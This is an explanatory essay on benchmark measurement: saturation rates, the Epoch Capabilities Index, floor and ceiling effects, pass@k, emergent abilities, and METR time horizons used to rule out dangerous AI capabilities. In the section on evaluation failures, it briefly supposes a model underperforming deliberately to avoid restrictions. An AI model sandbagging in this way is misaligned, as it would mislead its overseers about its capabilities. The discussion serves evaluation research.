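Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, show how fast models can improve on a test. When it came out, the best model scored 23.3 percent, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks reached 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which also estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The rise is a log-odds gain of 2.60, or about 0.32 a month. Suppose scores on a new test rise at the same pace, and the test stops being useful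 at 95 percent, where Dean sees very diminishing returns. A test that starts at 15 percent then lasts about 14 months, and one that starts at 60 percent lasts about 8.

Some of the 57-point rise probably came from the way testers ran the models. GPT-5 scored 23.3 percent at launch, but Scale AI's leaderboard lists it at 36.3 percent when run on its "high" setting with no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. If the 80.3 percent came from a similarly generous set-up, 36.3 percent is the fairer starting point, and the pace falls to 0.25 a month.

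| Starting score | Months to 95 percent at 0.32 a month | Months to 95 percent at 0.25 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18 | 24 |
| 15 percent | 14 | 19 |
| 30 percent | 12 | 15 |
| 60 percent | 8 | 10 |

Within Dean's range, the starting score matters little. A benchmark that starts at 15 percent instead of 30 lasts three or four months longer, but a designer could easily lose that time making the items harder.

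The weakest assumption is the constant pace. If the pace began at 0.32 a month and doubled every eight months, the test starting at 15 percent would last about 9 months and the one starting at 60 percent about 6, so the lower start would add three months instead of six. The calculation also assumes that the pace is constant in log-odds. If scores instead rose by a constant number of points each month, as a straight line from 23.3 to 80.3 would imply, the tests would last 11 and 5 months. The test with the lower start lasts longer in every version, but nobody can know beforehand by how much. The calculation also assumes that models can reach 95 percent, which they can't if too many items are faulty.

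A second benchmark suggests that 0.32 a month is not absurdly fast. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, GPT-5.2 scored 32 percent in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now lists the best score as 100 percent. At SWE-Bench Pro's pace, going from 32 to 95 percent would have taken a little over 11 months. Single companies can improve faster than the field. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on that tier in early 2026 and that its Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 percent.

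### Why a doubled score is not doubled ability

Everything so far has measured changes in scores, but people usually want to know about changes in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the fullest version of a serious objection to inferring one from the other. A student who gets six answers out of ten right has a score 50 percent higher than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50 percent better at mathematics. The vertical axis on a chart of benchmark scores likewise counts correct answers and has no natural unit of ability.

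How far the score moves depends on which items the designer chose. If a 200-item test happens to include 20 items that all depend on one technique, a model that learns the technique gains 10 points, compared with one point if only two items depend on it. A steep rise in scores over time can therefore mean that the models improved quickly, or that the designer included many items of similar difficulty.

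Switching to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. Lewis grants that the one-parameter theory gives a consistent unit, because a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every item, but argues that it measures the tendency to answer such items correctly rather than usefulness. How the two are related varies from task to task. An autopilot that gives the correct control input 90 percent of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value comes from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, a success rate of a few percent might be transformative, and reaching that rate would matter more than doubling it.

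Models' rankings mostly survive the objection. If one model clearly outscores another on a good coding benchmark, it is probably better at coding, which is all a buyer choosing between the two needs to know. The objection matters more for claims about how much or how fast models have improved, such as that a new model was a big leap or that progress is slowing down.

### Linking many benchmarks on one scale

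The usual reply is to build a common scale from many benchmarks, so that no single designer's choice of items sets the unit. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes and updates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They apply the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

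expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which takes the place of an item's discrimination. The more a benchmark's items vary in difficulty, the shallower its slope.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and used a program to fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to these scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, described in its *Methodology*, that gives a range of plausible values for each number. The data cannot determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects, because scores outside that range give little information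 about where the model belongs on the scale.

The method works because benchmarks overlap. Epoch AI gives scores on three mathematics tests, from schoolroom problems (GSM8K) through a mock competition (OTIS Mock AIME) to the easier tiers of FrontierMath:

| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 96 | 11 percent | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92 percent | 1 percent | |
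| o1-mini, medium (September 2024) | 135 | | 45 percent | 2 percent |
| GPT-5, high (August 2025) | 150 | | 91 percent | 27 percent |

No test in the table covers all four models, and none could usefully do so. GPT-4 took the first and second tests, and o1-mini and GPT-5 took the second and third. These overlaps put LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 on one scale, even though they have no test in common. Linking tests this way deals quite well with the problem of short-lived benchmarks, because when models score near the top of one, a harder one can extend the scale.

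The rise from 10 to 20 percent also equals a different number of index points on each benchmark, because under the formula a gain in index points is the gain in log-odds divided by the slope. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Going from 10 to 20 percent therefore takes about 10 index points on WeirdML and about 4 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the same doubling would represent almost nine months of progress on WeirdML and a little over three on ARC-AGI.

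The slopes also improve the lifespan estimate. If capability rises 14 points a year, a test that starts at 15 percent would reach 95 percent in about 19 months with ARC-AGI's slope, and in just over four years with WeirdML's. So a wide spread of difficulty can extend a test's life more than a low starting score does. But it also means that each gain in capability moves the score less, so detecting the gain takes more items.

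A doubled score sometimes comes with no gain in general capability. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scored 10 percent on FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 20 percent, both on their high settings. Their index values were nearly equal, at 144.3 and 144.1 respectively. GPT-5 mini may be better at this kind of problem, but its other results don't suggest that it was more capable overall.

### What the index cannot repair

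Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a move from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this because the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose determines the size of the intervals. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the benchmark scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the curve) and would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considers this fairly minor, since any sensible curve gives similar overall results.

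A bigger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests to separate the next models they expect, and most recent tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Epoch AI reports that the best index score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and points to a similar acceleration in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Lewis suggests that part of both accelerations may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. This is consistent with Lewis's suggestion, but it would also happen if the newer tests just separated models more sharply and the index had correctly allowed for that. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Findings of acceleration also call for caution because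 the detection method used by Ho and colleagues raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on simulated data that contained no acceleration.

The index also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer working on one skill can therefore make progress that hardly shows in the index. The *ADELE technical blog* objects to extracting abilities from whatever benchmarks exist, and proposes defining a moderate set in advance.

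Flaws in the underlying tests also carry over to the index. If companies train models for particular benchmarks, the models' index values rise too. Because the method of Ho and colleagues uses average scores rather than results on single items, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

The index is least reliable for new, hard tests, where developers would find it most useful. Ho and colleagues warn that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data falls on the flat bottom of the curve, and the estimated difficulty is very uncertain and probably too high.

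## Scores near zero: when a test is too hard to read

Suppose a developer writes 200 very hard items and the best model passes none of them. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading because a model that can pass a small share of such items could still fail these 200 by chance. A model with a true pass rate of r fails all 200 with probability (1 − r)^200, which drops to 5 percent when r is about 1.5 percent. Zero passes therefore rule out only rates above about 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent level. For other tests with no passes, three divided by the number of items is a good approximation of this limit.

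Models whose true success rates fall below that bound can still differ greatly. If one model's true rate is 0.03 percent and its successor's is 0.3 percent, the rate has risen tenfold. In log-odds, that is a gain of 2.3, nearly three times the gain from 10 to 20 percent. Yet the chance that both models score zero on the test is slightly more than half.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on 200 items is consistent with any true rate above about 98.5 percent, so a developer learns as little from a test that every model fails as from one that every model passes. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, assume that the cost of writing an item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. If so, items that are much too hard for current models are the most expensive to write and provide the least information, although they may become useful once models improve.

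The bound of 1.5 percent also assumes 200 different items. If the spreadsheet company's model failed all five attempts at each of 40 files, the safe bound would be about 7 percent, because all five failures on a file may have the same cause.

### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model gets some answers right. With four options, random guessing scores 25 percent on average, and this is the test's floor, the level at which all models too weak for the test end up. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

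score = k + (1 − k)/4

k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 30 percent therefore corresponds to knowing about 7 percent of the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this subtraction and also the three-parameter version of item response theory, which gives each item a minimum pass rate, c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Readers should check whether a published score already includes a correction. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that the scores for four of the six benchmarks in one of its analyses were already corrected.

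The correction removes the points that guessing adds on average, but not the noise that guessing adds. On 200 items, a model that guessed every answer would score 30 percent or more about 6 percent of the time. If a model went from knowing 7 percent of the answers to knowing 13 percent, its score would rise from 30 to 35 percent, only 1.1 standard errors. Without guessing, the same improvement would be 2.2 standard errors.

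Guessing reduces the information from a test more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. In the three-parameter version, with a discrimination of 1, the information in an attempt is k(1 − k) times (p − c)/p, where k is now the chance of passing the item without guessing, c is the chance of passing by guessing alone, and p is the overall chance of passing.

| Chance of passing without guessing | Pass rate with four options | Information without guessing | Information with guessing |
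|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 29 percent | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 15 percent | 36 percent | 0.128 | 0.040 |
| 50 percent | 63 percent | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 85 percent | 89 percent | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 95 percent | 96 percent | 0.048 | 0.035 |

Without guessing, attempts in the first and last rows give equal information, but with guessing, an attempt in the last row gives nearly six times as much as one in the first. This is because a weak model's pass may well be luck, while a strong model's failure still means that it couldn't solve the question. Dean's range of 10 to 30 percent makes little sense for a test that allows guessing unless it refers to the corrected score, in which case it corresponds to a raw score of about 33 to 48 percent.

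All this assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that a language model's floor may instead reflect memorization, the wording of the prompt or a bias toward certain answers. The assumption also fails when a model has partial knowledge. If it can always rule out two of the four options, it scores about 50 percent by guessing between the other two, and the corrected score implies that it knows a third of the answers, though it knows none for certain.

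Test designers can also discourage guessing. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses negative marking, where wrong answers lose points and the model may decline to answer. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point makes random guesses score zero on average. But the score also depends on how well the model can judge whether its answer is right, which may not be what the tester wanted to measure. Asking for a written answer with no options avoids the problem if a program can still check the result.

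### Many attempts at each item

An item that looks impossible may be one that the model passes once in a thousand tries. To find out, a tester can try it a thousand times and report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model's pass rate on the item is p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's true success rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 10 percent in 100 attempts, 63 percent in 1,000, and 95 percent in 3,000.

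Since nobody knows p, the tester makes n attempts and estimates pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in 20 attempts, a quarter of the possible groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 25 percent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that if no attempt succeeds, this estimate is zero for every k, even though the true probability may be above zero.

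The main drawback of making many attempts at each item is the computation required. A thousand attempts at each of 200 items makes 200,000 attempts, which is feasible for short mathematics answers that a program can check but hardly feasible for agent tasks that take hours. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation by stopping work on each item after the first or second success. Easy items then need few attempts, and most of the computation goes to the hard ones, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts.

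Making a few attempts at each item and extrapolating would take even less compute. But Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that extrapolating generally requires an assumption about how pass rates vary across items, because the counts from n attempts per item determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many items there are. For example, 16 attempts at an item will almost always all fail whether its true pass rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but 1,000 attempts will usually include at least one success at the first rate and almost never at the second.

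Singh and Singh measured the problem by taking public data with 10,000 attempts per task and calculating what 16 attempts per task would have shown. For four pairings of a model with a benchmark, they asked how often 1,000 attempts at a task would all fail. The highest answer compatible with the 16-attempt results was 1.5 times the lowest in the mildest case and more than 2,600 times in the worst. In one set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20 percent. Sixteen attempts at that problem would almost certainly all have failed, making it look impossible. In a set of 140 programming tasks, 87 had no successes in 10,000 attempts, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.03 percent on each.

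Designers who collect "impossible" problems face the same uncertainty. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) selected problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row, but notes that this doesn't guarantee a true pass rate of zero. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 128 attempts 28 percent of the time.

With enough attempts, guessing becomes a problem even on tests where a single guess is rarely right. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that picks at random has a pass rate of 0.1 percent but a pass@1,000 of 63 percent. On a test with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks where random guessing scores essentially zero. For a task of naming films from emoji, they removed titles that were common words.

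A high pass@k is also of limited use to users, since someone with a thousand answers still has to find the right one. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. In the banking scenario, its average pass rate rose from 48 to 62 percent. But across all five scenarios, the two versions no longer differed significantly at five attempts per task, and at 20 they were almost level. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. A developer who looked only at pass@20 would have missed most of the improvement.

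### Partial credit

Another approach is to grade parts of the task. Suppose an item consists of ten spreadsheet repairs, each with the same independent chance of success, and the model passes only if all ten succeed.

| Success rate per repair | Chance of passing the item | Expected passes on 200 such items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.2 |
| 60 percent | 0.6 percent | 1.2 |
| 70 percent | 2.8 percent | 5.6 |
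| 80 percent | 10.7 percent | 21 |
| 90 percent | 34.9 percent | 70 |
| 95 percent | 59.9 percent | 120 |

A tester who counts only complete passes sees almost no change between the first two rows and then a steep climb, even though the number of repairs rises steadily throughout.

Partial results can also give a much tighter bound on the chance of complete success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 safety test by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task into four milestones and ran an agent ten times from a prepared starting point at each. Two Gemini models failed all 40 runs, and the researchers put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have put the bound at about 9 percent. The milestone bound is lower because the agent has to pass all four, so the probabilities of passing each one multiply.

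The multiplication is valid only if the prepared starting points resemble the situations an agent would reach on its own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites evidence that milestone estimates can fall below the true rate of complete success. One plausible reason is that an agent may find a route that skips a milestone.

Partial credit takes human work, because somebody has to define the steps, write a check for each and perhaps prepare the starting points. It also stops tracking the ability of interest when the steps differ greatly in difficulty. If a model succeeds at each of nine repairs 90 percent of the time but never at the tenth, it earns 81 percent of the credit on average and still cannot repair the file. Further progress on the nine would raise its score without bringing it any closer to a full repair.

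### The probability of the right answer

The method that takes the least compute doesn't need repeated attempts. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can feed in the question followed by the correct answer and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer, so the tester can see a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

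The tester needs a single correct answer to look up and access to these probabilities, which companies often don't give to outsiders. Hu and colleagues note that many tasks have several valid solutions, so the probability of one reference solution isn't the probability of success. For instance, different formulas can usually repair the same faulty spreadsheet. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability also depends on what it wrote, so the tester still has to sample the reasoning.

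Even on multiple-choice questions, the right answer can become more probable without the model becoming more likely to choose it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score correlated with training compute. When the score was the log of the right answer's probability, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions in a hard science set. That fell to about 40 percent when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options. The correlation was weaker still when the score recorded only whether the model chose the right answer.

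This happens because the probabilities of wrong options change too. Suppose the right answer's probability rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, while a tempting wrong one rises from 0.2 to 5 percent. The wrong answer was twice as likely as the right one and is now five times as likely. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options, is also smooth, but it hardly helped. A developer can use the right answer's probability as an early sign of progress, but should check that it predicts passes on items where both can be measured.

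### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models improve gradually while their scores stay near zero. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters.

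A score at chance can mislead researchers about why a model fails. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. They apply the ten-repair calculation to tokens. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, the chance of getting a long answer entirely right stays near zero and then rises sharply. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and picking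 the right option. When the researchers rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept exact match but generated more test items, the small models scored above zero.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact match can hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that the right answer was becoming more probable while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this explained the jumps only partly at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps to get partly right.

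Hu and colleagues agreed that too few test results can hide progress, but they objected to changing the score because people care whether the whole answer is right, not how many of its tokens are. They kept pass-or-fail grading and had models attempt each item up to 100,000 times. Small models that would have scored zero in ordinary testing passed around one attempt in 100,000, and the pass rate rose steadily with model size. Using results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass 5.99 percent of attempts on a programming test, and it did. Their prediction for a second series of models was less exact, at 4.40 percent against an actual 4.28.

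However, their results don't entirely support the mirage argument. On five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, which their formula didn't allow. They proved that a chain of steps, each improving according to that formula, would improve more and more slowly instead. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on two large multiple-choice tests, the right answer's probability and the Brier score also improved only after a model's general prediction error had fallen below a threshold.

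Later work suggests that chance in training explains part of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump wherever the results happened to switch from one group to the other. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule alone did not create them.

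Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual models through training. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times for different random starts, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. Transplanting the later attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump gave that copy most of the ability.

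This is bad news for a developer whose model scores zero, because even the smoothest measure would have given little warning of the jump. However, the evidence comes from models of at most 410 million parameters. The saved copies were also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a quick but smooth rise between two copies would look like a sudden jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

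The risk is probably greatest for narrow tests. A model that learns a hundred separate skills at random times will gain points gradually on a benchmark that covers them all, even if it learns each skill suddenly. If all 200 items on a benchmark depend on one skill, the score may stay at zero until the model learns it.

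## When a low score is evidence that a model cannot do something

If a model fails all 200 items of a test, its pass rate on items of that kind is probably below 1.5 percent. Safety decisions usually need a broader conclusion, such as that a new model can't do a researcher's job unaided or can't guide a novice through making a weapon. A low score supports such a conclusion only if the items are sound, the model tried and had adequate tools, time and instructions, and the test tasks were no harder than the real ones.

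### Four ways the inference can fail

A model can solve an item and still be marked wrong because the scoring program has an error. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, removed 15 of its 170 software tasks and revised 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat.

The second premise concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. GPT-5 scored 23.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro at first and 36.3 percent under a more generous set-up. Taking the first score as its limit would have underestimated GPT-5 by 0.63 in log-odds, or two to two and a half months of progress at the pace models later improved on that test.

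The software around the model can affect its score even when the budget stays the same. When METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. GPT-4o could handle tasks of about 9 minutes in Vivaria and 6 in Inspect, and o3 could handle tasks of about 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The other three models showed no significant difference, and on a later, larger set of tasks the gaps nearly disappeared.

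To find out what a new model can do, METR tries different software on a small development set and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set and checks whether the token budget was large enough, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Using separate sets stops testers from tuning the setup to the test. But testers can show that a setup is inadequate only by finding a better one, and they can never show that no better one exists. A measured score is therefore closer to a lower bound on ability than to an upper one.

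A model can also get a low score on questions it could answer. If its developer trained it to refuse questions about weapons, each refusal counts as a failure, though the model may answer correctly when someone rephrases the question. A model might also underperform deliberately if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

The last premise fails when the test is too hard. Suppose a company wants to show that its model can't break into a small firm's network. It tests the model against a simulated bank with professional defenders, and the model fails every time. These failures don't show that the model would fail against the small firm, because the bank is harder to break into.

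### Hard for today's model, easy for a dangerous one

Tracking progress calls for items harder than the current model can manage, but ruling out a dangerous ability calls for items slightly easier than that ability. Here are the pass rates that the one-parameter formula gives for three models, one of which has just reached the level of ability that would be dangerous:

| Difficulty of the items | Model 5 units below the dangerous level | Model 1 unit below | Model at the dangerous level |
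|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the dangerous level | 5 percent | 73 percent | 88 percent |
| At the dangerous level | 1 percent | 27 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 units above it | 0.03 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |

With 20 independent items of the hardest kind, the dangerous model would fail all of them 38 percent of the time, so a score of zero is very weak evidence of safety. With 20 of the easiest kind, it would score 50 percent or lower less than once in 20,000 tests, so even a score of 50 percent rules out the dangerous model.

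Items at the dangerous level would separate the last two models slightly better, as the information formula suggests. But to choose them, the tester would have to know how hard the dangerous project is on the test's scale, and usually nobody does. If the items turn out harder than the project, a low score gives false reassurance, which is normally a worse mistake than the false alarm a high score raises when the items turn out easier.

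One test can serve both purposes while models are still weak. On the easiest set in the table, the weakest model scores 5 percent, which leaves plenty of headroom, and a dangerous model would score 88 percent. The two purposes conflict when a model is one unit short of dangerous. It then scores 73 percent, uncomfortably close to 88, on items easy enough that failing them would rule the ability out. Harder items would restore the headroom, but failing them would be little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

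### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's suite of software tasks is the best-documented case of a test running into this conflict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Length here is the time a task takes a human expert, not the time it takes the model. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

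METR (2026) sets out the formula in a note on its modelling choices:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how fast the model's pass rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the two-parameter formula of item response theory, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty, and the slope belongs to the model instead of the item. A program finds the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the fit.

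The human times are rougher than the formula suggests. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurements for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

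Tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failing one two-hour task is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail another.

### Why the upper bound widened

| Model | 50 percent horizon | Upper 95 percent bound | Bound divided by horizon |
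|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 60 hours | 5 |

The first two rows are estimates from January 2026, before METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons somewhat. The jump in the third row comes from having too few failures. Locating the point where the pass rate falls to 50 percent requires tasks on both sides of it, but Opus 4.6 passed more than 80 percent of the tasks, and only a dozen or so were too hard for it to pass reliably.

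METR calculates its intervals by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each draw. When a draw includes few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve falls slowly and reaches 50 percent at a long task length. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so an upper bound of 60 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

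The central estimate was also fragile. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of one group of five tasks. In another check, METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because a few failures on very easy tasks no longer bent the curve.

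A model may also occasionally complete tasks much longer than its 50 percent horizon, and a success rate of one in five would be enough for many dangerous projects. If a model's 80 percent horizon is a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, the fitted curve gives it a one-in-five chance on tasks ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, but the curve gives it a one-in-five chance on tasks of more than 100 hours. The suite couldn't be used to check that estimate.

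Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to distrust long extrapolations. They used data from 26 models to estimate the shape of the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans, and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the relation can flatten within the suite's range of task lengths, it may also change beyond the longest tasks.

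The growth trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error that affects all models alike hardly matters for tracking progress, but it can mislead someone who needs to know whether a particular model is below a fixed limit.

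### The suite in late 2026

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. An update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

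Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, which makes them easier than much real work of the same length. This suits a test meant to rule out an ability, because a model that fails these tasks will probably fail messier ones too, but a model that passes may still be unable to do the real job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work.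 At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam addresses. Still, its size suggests that a model can score near the maximum on a test while remaining well short of the ability the test was supposed to rule out.

### When the tests run out

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had used tests to rule out this ability in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests, so the company surveyed 16 of its own researchers instead. They said the model couldn't do the job.

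Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, forecast in early 2026 that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models. Designers can write longer tasks, but it costs more to time people on them for comparison. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which Chan estimated would cost well over a million dollars.

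The November figures make the problem look worse. A horizon of 40 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 150 hours in seven months. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 15,000 hours, and each attempt would take about a month of full-time work, more than a quarter of the doubling time.

The forecast seems plausible for software and AI research but less convincing for benchmarks in general, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A test in a field where models are still weak could remain informative for longer.

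### Uplift studies, expert judgment and outside assessors

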